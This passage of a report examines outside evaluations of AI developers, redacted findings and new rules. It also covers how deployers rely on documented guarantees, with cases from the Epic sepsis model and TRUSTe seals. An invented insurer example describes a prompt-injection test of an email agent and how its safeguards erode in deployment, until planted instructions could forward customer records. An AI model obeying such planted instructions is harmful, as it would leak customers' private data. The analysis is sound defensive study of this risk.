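The pilot also let companies leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their private information. This probably helped METR recruit them, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. If ten companies joined such a pilot, three had a serious problem, and two of those three left, the published report would show one problem among eight companies.

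### OpenAI's restrictions

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get employee-like access. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) that its access is not comparable. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

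Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, and thought its partners were credible. He also concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. Both judgements seem right. Narrow access may be enough for a narrow question. For example, Transluce wants to know how well OpenAI's tests capture deception and similar behaviour, and it can learn a lot about that from the tests and past transcripts. It is much less likely to find a problem that nobody thought to test for.

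The limits on Apollo's conversations with employees matter more. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. This could discourage the employees who know something embarrassing from contacting Apollo. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour, but it lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report if the only evidence for it is an employee's word. Refusing to confirm a statement has a drawback for OpenAI, because Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it weakens the report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*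 (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and describes them as an essential part of the agreement.

Transluce's agreement has a different kind of restriction, which bars its staff from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though they can study at least one such model. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, so the public might learn nothing about the systems that matter most for sabotage inside the company. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over OpenAI, will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

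Goodfire's work is harder to classify as independent review. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work. The work may still make the models safer, but deployers should not count it as a check on OpenAI's claims.

### The redacted METR assessment

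METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research tested the new terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to it for eleven weeks and interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times. METR published its conclusions on 5 November.

Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR said so at the top of the assessment and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. A UK parliamentary committee then asked for the full report. Parliamentary committees can take evidence in confidence, so the committee could receive the report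 without publishing it.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. There is a safety reason for this, because if rapid AI progress is dangerous, a detailed account of how one company got faster could be dangerous too. But Anthropic would also have commercial reasons to hide the same details, and readers cannot tell from a redaction which motive was stronger.

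In the companion review, METR was able to publish the figure of 1.97 and its criticism of Anthropic's public wording. This is some evidence that Anthropic did not simply remove whatever was unflattering, because a company using its redaction right to protect its reputation would have been tempted to remove these first.

The redacted evidence still matters a lot, because METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about what the evidence means, as well as its accuracy in reporting it, and they cannot see whether they would have judged differently.

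### The case for confidentiality and the case for public evidence

Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see the private information and publish "reasoned conclusions" along with whatever evidence they can share. Brundage and colleagues take a similar view and compare AI auditing to financial auditing, in which outsiders rely on a published opinion without seeing the accounts behind it. To reduce the risk of leaks, they suggest measures such as showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site, or having an AI system summarise it. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report.

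In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra argues that reducing the risk of losing control of AI will probably require technical standards that apply to every company. Writing those standards first requires a shared understanding of how large the risk is and how well current safeguards work. She thinks companies' present safety claims are too vague for an auditor to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She therefore argues that outside investigators should spend less effort verifying claims and more producing evidence, and should publish as much of that evidence as possible.

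The comparison to financial auditing is flawed. An accountant's one-page opinion is useful because detailed rules set out what accounts must contain, and readers know roughly what the accountant checked. No such rules define "low" when METR agrees that a risk is "low", so readers have to rely more on the evidence.

Cotra expects three benefits from publishing it. First, companies could learn about one another's safety work in enough detail to copy it. They find it socially and legally difficult to share these details privately, so they mostly learn from each other's public documents. Second, scientists outside the companies could help write the standards. These scientists would also be harmed by a catastrophe, but have less to gain from fast progress than the companies do. Third, readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly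 one.

The first benefit is the hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's position, since details that help a competitor copy a safety method could also help it build more capable models. But a company can explain how it monitors its agents, or what went wrong in an incident, without revealing much about how it trains models faster. Cotra's argument is therefore strongest for evidence about safeguards and incidents. It is weakest for evidence about training and computing, which was largely the subject of the question METR studied at Anthropic.

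Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on its methods but not its code or its prompts to AI models. She still thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the findings about as well as she can. Six weeks after her essay, METR published the assessment of Anthropic, whose findings a careful reader clearly could not interpret as well as she could.

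### Reporting the limits

Reviewers who cannot publish the evidence can still report what they were unable to see or share. METR, Apollo and Transluce have all negotiated some right to do this. Transluce will disclose the most about its access, including what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It will record its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make its pilot easier to compare with other reviews.

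Warnings about redactions are much more useful if reviewers must give one whenever a redaction matters to their conclusions. Suppose 20 out of 100 reviews have such redactions. If reviewers always disclose them, a review without a warning has none. If reviewers disclose them only half the time, 90 reviews carry no warning, and 10 of those (11%) have an important redaction. In METR's four-company pilot, a warning depended on METR judging a redaction to be highly relevant. METR acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without a warning being given.

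A reviewer who has seen the full text can also judge whether the redactions were justified. METR (2026) did this in March for Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It had the unredacted version, and its criteria included how much Anthropic had removed and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for the redactions. Such a review is better than a notice that redactions exist, because it gives readers an informed second opinion on the developer's motives. It would have been especially useful in November, when the redacted material was the evidence for METR's own conclusions.

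Readers can also learn from changes made before publication. METR released two versions of its May review and recommended that people read the first, which assessed Anthropic's report as METR originally received it. The second took account of expected corrections. METR handled the summary of its Mythos 5.1 evaluation differently. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had an opportunity to edit it, and METR then approved it for Anthropic's system card. METR disclosed this arrangement, but readers cannot tell what, if anything, Anthropic changed.

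These measures let readers see how much is missing, which should affect how much weight they give the verdict, and they make it somewhat embarrassing for a developer to refuse reasonable requests. They don't let outsiders check a conclusion, but a developer could have it checked by showing the full evidence to a second reviewer or a regulator.

### What the rules require in December 2026

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most specific requirements for outside testing. Signing it is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025. Signatories with the most capable models must have qualified independent evaluators test those models for systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the public across the EU. A company can skip outside testing in two main cases. The first is when its model is similarly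 safe to, or safer than, one that has already been assessed. The second is when it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

The code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their models after release, including versions with fewer safeguards. The access is mostly to the models themselves, so an evaluator who wanted to interview staff or search internal messages would usually still have to negotiate for permission.

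Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require an audit, so a developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by disclosing that.

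SB 53 contains a version of meta-transparency. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe the nature of the redactions and the reasons for them, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules cover the developer's own documents, so they would not have applied directly to METR's assessment.

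At the federal level, the main document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. Its commitments are voluntary, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. On 3 December, the White House announced dates for them, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
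| --- | --- |
| Set up its own model safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check its compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the other deadlines is also awkward, because the companies are to hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to check. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as calling these "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company will write its own.

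OpenAI has presented its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz found this plausible, which suggests that a company may have to do little to comply. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and its staff cannot publish results about internal-only models.

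## How deployers come to rely on documented guarantees

METR and other reviewers read a developer's claims line by line, but most deployers never do. They usually encounter a claim as a tick in a supplier's questionnaire or a clause in a contract, after several people have shortened it. Each of those people is likely to have dropped some of its conditions.

### From a test result to a working installation

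In an invented example, a developer tests an AI agent that reads email and reports that it obeyed none of the instructions planted in 300 test emails. By the 3/*n* rule, the agent would probably obey fewer than about 1% of planted instructions when the emails and attackers are like those in the test. The developer's document lists five conditions: the agent was version 4, its content filter was on, a person approved every outgoing message, the emails were in English, and the testers had not studied the filter.

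A software company builds the agent into a product for handling insurance claims, and a regional insurer considers buying it. The insurer's 200-item procurement questionnaire includes a question about whether the product resists prompt injection. The salesperson answers "Yes, 0% attack success in testing" and links to the developer's document. The contract requires the software company to "maintain reasonable safeguards against prompt injection" and lets it update the model at any time.

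The insurer's IT staff then install the product. The filter keeps blocking scanned claim forms, so they turn it off for attachments. They also let the agent send routine replies by itself, because the insurer bought the product to save that work. Some customers write in Spanish. Six months later, the software company moves to version 5.

| Condition of the test | Questionnaire | Contract | Installation |
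| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 4 | Behind the link | Supplier may change it | Version 5 |
| Filter on | Behind the link | Missing | Off for attachments |
| A person approves outgoing messages | Behind the link | Missing | Routine replies go out unapproved |
| Emails in English | Behind the link | Missing | English and Spanish |
| Attackers have not studied the filter | Behind the link | Missing | Unknown |

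No one in this example lies or does anything very foolish. The insurer needs short answers to compare suppliers, the software company's lawyers will not promise a number for a model that another company controls, and the IT staff solve a real problem. But no one knows both about the test and that the filter is off. Even if everyone is more careful, and each of the five conditions independently has a 90% chance of surviving to the installation, all five survive only 59% of the time.

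Some of these losses matter more than others. The Spanish emails may make little difference, but an agent that sends messages without approval could forward a customer's records to whoever planted the instruction. A simple remedy would be to attach the five conditions to the contract and have the installer confirm each one.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals had a similar experience with a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, released the tool in 2018. It gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes. Epic developed it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. By 2021 the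 tool had 170 customers, which ran hundreds of hospitals.

Epic reported an AUC, or area under the curve, of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these (67%) at an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of those stays involved sepsis, so about seven in eight were false alarms.

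Many of the correct alerts added little, because doctors were already treating the patient. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The tool had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at about the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes later research in which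 the model did no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before patients received tests or treatment.

Singh said the two sides differed over the definition of sepsis and its timing; he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic's figure could therefore be correct for what it had measured, while a hospital that read "predicts sepsis" would reasonably expect a warning before its doctors noticed the condition.

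### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic objected that the researchers had set a low alert threshold. It said this would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, but attending doctors and nurses would want a higher one. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company as saying that each health system needs to set its own thresholds and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might have missed. Epic also told Fierce Healthcare, for *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, that customers could see the full formula and the accuracy measurements.

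The point about thresholds is fair for the number of alerts. But a higher threshold would reduce false alarms by missing more cases, and this one already missed two thirds. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the AUC, which covers all thresholds. The 183 patients would be a real benefit if staff had time to assess everyone who triggered an alert.

The model did better at some other health systems than at Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside validations of the original model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. A buyer could not have known from Epic's figure where in this range its own results would fall.

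Epic released a second version in 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that development had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. The new version still addressed much of the criticism. Epic adopted an international definition of sepsis and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it.

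*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions of the model on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems.

| | Epic's reported AUC | AUC at the four systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Second version | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 |

This time, Epic's figure was about right, but a hospital that relied on it could still have chosen the wrong alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare, in Georgia, needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases. False alarms were still common, and only 13% to 26% of flagged encounters turned out to be sepsis.

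The good results come from four health systems that had first trained the model on their own patients, so the results don't cover hospitals that skip this step. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who had met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

### Local validation

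A deployer can test whether a guarantee holds in its own setting, which is called local validation. The deployer runs the system on its own cases, hides the output from staff, and then compares the output with what happened in those cases.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They trained the model on about 250,000 of the group's past encounters. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient, while the researchers left it unchanged and stored the scores where clinicians couldn't see them. They then compared the scores with the outcomes of 198,494 encounters. The group would consider using the model in care only after this test.

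They learned several things they could not have learned from Epic's document. For the same patients and scores, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. With the definition Epic had adopted, it was 0.89. But 68% of the encounters were emergency visits by patients who then went home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75. It was also 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactic acid test, which is often an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis.

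The group could also work out how many alerts to expect. A threshold of 9 would catch 82% of sepsis cases, and about one in nine flagged encounters would be sepsis. Across the nine hospitals, that is roughly 250 flagged encounters a day, about 29 of them sepsis. Whether this is a good trade depends on how many nurses the hospitals have free to check them.

The insurer's staff could test their email agent the same way, by running it on a few hundred old emails, including some with planted instructions, with the settings they planned to use. They would quickly find that the filter blocked scanned forms, and could ask the developer for a fix before signing the contract.

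### How many hospitals check

In 2024, 82% of US hospitals with predictive AI reported evaluating at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% reported evaluating all or most, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a report from ONC, the US government's health technology office. Another 15% did not know. Large hospitals and those in multi-hospital systems were more likely to evaluate their models. But "evaluated" could cover anything from a study like Mass General Brigham's to a look at the vendor's own report.

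Paige Nong and others used the 2023 survey to ask more specifically about local data. MedTech Dive reports that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had used their own data to check accuracy, and 44% to check for bias. Hospitals that built their own models ran these checks more often, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Nong and her colleagues thought this was because building and checking models take similar skills. About a quarter of hospitals used only models from their record vendor, and hospitals that depend on the vendor are probably the least able to check its figures.

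None of this measures over-reliance directly. A hospital may leave a model unchecked because it trusts the vendor or because it has nobody to do the work, and the unchecked model may be fine. The Michigan researchers measured how badly the sepsis model performed, but not how many hospitals had installed it because of Epic's figures. The model came with record software the hospitals already had, which might have been reason enough to use it. It is therefore only a plausible inference that hospitals relied too heavily on Epic's document.

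Even less information is available about newer systems. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% in a survey the year before. Of the hospitals using it in 2025, 85% had at least some tools from third parties. Many such tools run on another company's language model, which adds a step between the model's developer and the hospital. Nobody seems to have counted how many hospitals read the model's system card before buying.

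### When relying on the document is reasonable

Small deployers often cannot test a system well. A hospital with 2,000 stays a year, 3% of them involving sepsis, would have only 60 cases after a year of silent testing. If the model caught 36 of them, the hospital could be 95% confident only that the model's true detection rate was between about 48% and 72%. Mass General Brigham had 5,832 cases, enough to measure the same rate to within about one percentage point. Epic might also release another version before the small hospital finished its test.

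It would also be wasteful for every hospital to repeat the same study, just as a clinic does not rerun a drug trial before prescribing the drug. But regulators examine drug trials, while a software vendor's accuracy sheet may not have been reviewed by anyone outside the company.

The small hospital could reasonably rely on a validation done elsewhere if the researchers tested the same version with similar settings on comparable patients, and counted as success what the hospital wants from the tool. Checking this takes perhaps an afternoon, and would have led the hospital to the right question about Epic's original model, provided it could find out how Epic had defined the onset of sepsis. The second version did better at Emory, whose data came from a mix of academic and community hospitals, than at the large referral centres, so a community hospital would learn more from Emory's results than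 from Michigan's.

The amount of checking needed also depends on how much harm an error could do. A model that predicts missed appointments needs much less checking than one whose output nurses might take as a sign that a patient is safe.

### What developers write down

Deployers can check the fit only if developers record the conditions, and many don't. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 had a model card, and that these models accounted for about 90% of downloads. They searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in.

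| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

Most developers explained how they had made the model, but few explained how well it worked or where it failed. Only 8% of the sections describing a model's uses mentioned uses to avoid. The figures predate the current generation of models and include many hobby projects, so they are a poor guide to the long system cards of the largest developers.

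Liang and colleagues also tested whether model cards affect downloads. One of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. They then measured downloads for the three weeks before and after adding the cards, and compared the change with that of 92 similar models. Downloads rose by 29% for the 16 models in one batch. They rose by 2% for both the 26 models in the other batch and the comparison group.

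The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This is not very convincing, because they uploaded the two batches only a week apart and the holiday fell within three weeks of both. It should also have reduced downloads in the comparison group. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that cards attract users. It doesn't show whether those users read the limitations, since a long card may attract them simply by making a model look more professional.

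From January 2025, American hospitals had a legal right to better documentation of predictive tools. Certified record software that offered such a tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among them the tool's intended use and patients, its known limits, how the developer had validated it, and how it would be maintained. Much the same conditions were lost before reaching the insurer. In October 2026, the government removed the requirement as part of a wider deregulation, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of which takes effect in late December.

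The regulator cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The evidence may indeed be lacking, but the requirement had been in force for only about a year, hardly long enough to demonstrate much. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label. Hospitals can still ask for the information in their contracts, though a small hospital has little bargaining power with its record vendor.

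### Privacy seals

A buyer who can neither test a product nor find its conditions may look for a badge instead. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified their privacy practices for a fee. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically for junk mail, spyware and scams. (Edelman was on its advisory board.)

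| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or collected email addresses.

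A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, because the sites with most to gain from looking safe were the keenest to apply, so the seal need not have made any site worse. A strict certifier could have corrected this by rejecting bad applicants, but TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. BBBOnLine, a stricter scheme, had only 3 untrustworthy sites among 287, though these numbers are too small to show that its members were better than average. It was slow to process applications and later closed to new ones.

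TRUSTe (2006) had responded to an earlier version of Edelman's research by saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both statements can be true without contradicting Edelman, because rejecting 12% of applicants helps only if the rejected sites include the worst ones, and TRUSTe's figures don't compare applicants with sites that never applied.

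A better defence is that Edelman and TRUSTe measured different things. TRUSTe's privacy programme did not restrict how much email a site sent or what its downloads did, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But visitors seem to have read the seal as a general sign of good conduct. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications, but the seal did not include that warning.

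If any supplier can produce a document that counts as a system card, asking whether a supplier publishes one does not help a buyer tell good products from bad ones, and weak suppliers have the most reason to produce one. A buyer would learn more by asking which version the supplier tested, with which settings, and what the tests found, because a supplier with a poor product would find those questions harder to answer well.

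### When the model changes after the document

A guarantee can also become wrong over time. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes an analysis by the news site STAT, which found that a sepsis algorithm's predictive value dropped significantly when the pandemic changed who was in hospital. The algorithm's documented accuracy would have been wrong even if the algorithm itself had not changed.

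Suppliers of online AI services usually update the model themselves, sometimes without telling the customer. An update that improves average performance can make results worse on one customer's task. The insurer in the example could ask for notice of each new version and keep a set of its own emails with known correct answers. If it reruns 300 of them after every update, it has a 95% chance of noticing a new fault that affects 1% of such emails. This works less well for deliberate attacks, because attackers do not keep sending the emails the insurer has saved.

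Sometimes a document describes a newer version of a system than the one a deployer has installed. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model, four years after the Michigan study and three years after Epic released a replacement. Staff at these organisations could easily find the good results for "the Epic sepsis model" and assume that they described the version they were using.

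## How readers respond to stated limits

A developer's document will cover some threats, exclude others and leave many unmentioned. Ideally, a deployer reading it would be more careful about the excluded threats, and even more careful about the unmentioned ones. Economists, psychologists and accounting researchers have tested how people react to similar gaps and admissions, though rarely with documents about AI. People usually notice a stated limit, but this doesn't always change what they do.

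### What silence should tell a reader

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained how sceptical buyers could force sellers to disclose everything. Suppose AI products have safety grades from 1 to 5, all equally common. Each developer knows its grade and can prove it but cannot fake it. If only developers with a 5 publish, buyers will assume that a silent developer has the average of the other grades, 2.5. Developers with a 4 then gain by publishing. That lowers the average among the silent ones to 2, so developers with a 3 publish too. In the end only developers with a 1 have no reason to publish, and buyers treat silence as a 1.

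Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested how people respond to withheld information. In a simple game, a sender could reveal or withhold private information, and a receiver had to respond. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, unless they got repeated feedback. Deployers rarely get such feedback, because serious incidents are uncommon and a company may use a product for years without learning what its developer left out.

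A made-up example shows how sceptical a reader should be. Suppose 30% of the areas that developers could report on have a serious weakness, and developers report on 90% of the sound areas but only 30% of the weak ones. Of 100 areas:

| | Sound | Weak | Share weak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentioned | 63 | 9 | 12.5% |
| Not mentioned | 7 | 21 | 75% |
| All | 70 | 30 | 30% |

An unmentioned area therefore has a 75% chance of being weak, but a reader who drew no conclusion from the omission would still put the chance at 30%.

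The chance that an unmentioned area is weak depends on why developers stay silent. Grossman and Milgrom's argument holds only if buyers know that the seller has the information and can disclose it at no cost. AI developers sometimes stay silent for reasons other than weakness, such as when the details would help attackers. If such reasons kept them from reporting on 40% of the sound areas, an unmentioned area would have a 43% chance of being weak.

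Developers also leave out areas they have not tested. Suppose they have not tested 20 of the 100 areas, these 20 are as likely to be weak as the rest, and the developers report on the other 80 as before. If they omit the untested areas without comment, an unmentioned area has a 54% chance of being weak. If they label the untested areas "not tested", readers can infer that a labelled area has a 30% chance of being weak and that an area with neither a label nor a report has a 75% chance.

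An admitted gap should worry readers less than an unexplained one, as long as developers don't describe weaknesses they know about as gaps. Readers who react only to what they see will worry more about the admitted gap, so a developer that admits its gaps will look worse to them than one that doesn't mention them.

### Disclosed conflicts of interest

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked whether it helps people to know that their adviser has a conflict of interest. Cain's dissertation describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 147 students, who acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined a jar of coins closely and suggested its value. Estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away, and made their own estimate.

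Estimators always earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. Some estimators with conflicted advisers saw a note about the conflict in large bold type under the advice.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
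| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers gave worse advice when their conflict of interest was disclosed. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two possible reasons. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect estimators to discount what they say, or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Estimators who knew about the conflict did discount the advice more, by about $2.50 on average, but the advice had gone up by $4.

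The result is not clear-cut. The jars held $18.16 on average, and the average estimate with disclosure was almost exactly right because the inflated advice happened to offset people's tendency to guess too low. The errors were still larger because individual estimates were more scattered. The fall in earnings narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

Cain's second experiment, with 261 people, avoided the first problem by using local houses, whose prices people could judge better. Each pair worked together for four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers suggested about $204,000 when they had no conflict, $236,000 when they had an undisclosed one, and $255,000 when they had a disclosed one. The estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make their estimates more accurate.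 So people can respond to a clear disclosure, but they benefit only if they discount the advice by more than the extra exaggeration that disclosure causes.

A scope statement reveals a gap in coverage, whereas these disclosures revealed a motive to mislead. Their closest parallel is an evaluator's disclosure of who paid it. A developer that has listed its exclusions might also feel entitled to make bolder claims about everything else, but nobody seems to have tested this.

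Developers and evaluators also have reputations to protect, unlike the students in the first experiment. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment with advisers who did. They warn that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and suggest it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that some experiments have found disclosure helpful, but argue that these experiments often made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. Bias in an AI evaluation would probably be much subtler, so the pessimistic results seem more relevant.

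### Admitting a fault

Advertising researchers have studied "two-sided" messages, which mention a product's drawbacks as well as its strengths. Kuster and Eisend, in *Immediate and Delayed Effects of Message Sidedness*, draw on earlier work that includes Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. People find the source of a two-sided message more credible but tend to like the message less.

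Readers' responses also depend on whether the author answers the stated drawback. Outside advertising, messages that raise an objection and rebut it are more credible and persuasive than one-sided messages, while messages that leave the objection unanswered are less persuasive than one-sided ones and no more credible. Outclaw's note is closer to a rebuttal because it tells users what to do about each exclusion, while a bare "out of scope" is closer to an unanswered objection.

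A more persuasive statement of limits is not necessarily better for safety. A reader who sees a remedy next to an exclusion may feel reassured and never apply the remedy, while an exclusion with no remedy may rightly deter a customer. Most of this research measured people's attitudes to a message, so it provides little evidence of whether a hospital or bank would add a safeguard.

Admitting a motive affects readers differently from admitting a fault. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, which covers 61 papers, found that disclosing that an article or post was sponsored made it less credible to readers and made them more resistant to it. An evaluator that discloses payment from a developer should therefore expect to lose some trust, even if its work is good. This gives it a reason not to mention the payment unless all evaluators have to disclose theirs.

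### Ranges and vague caveats

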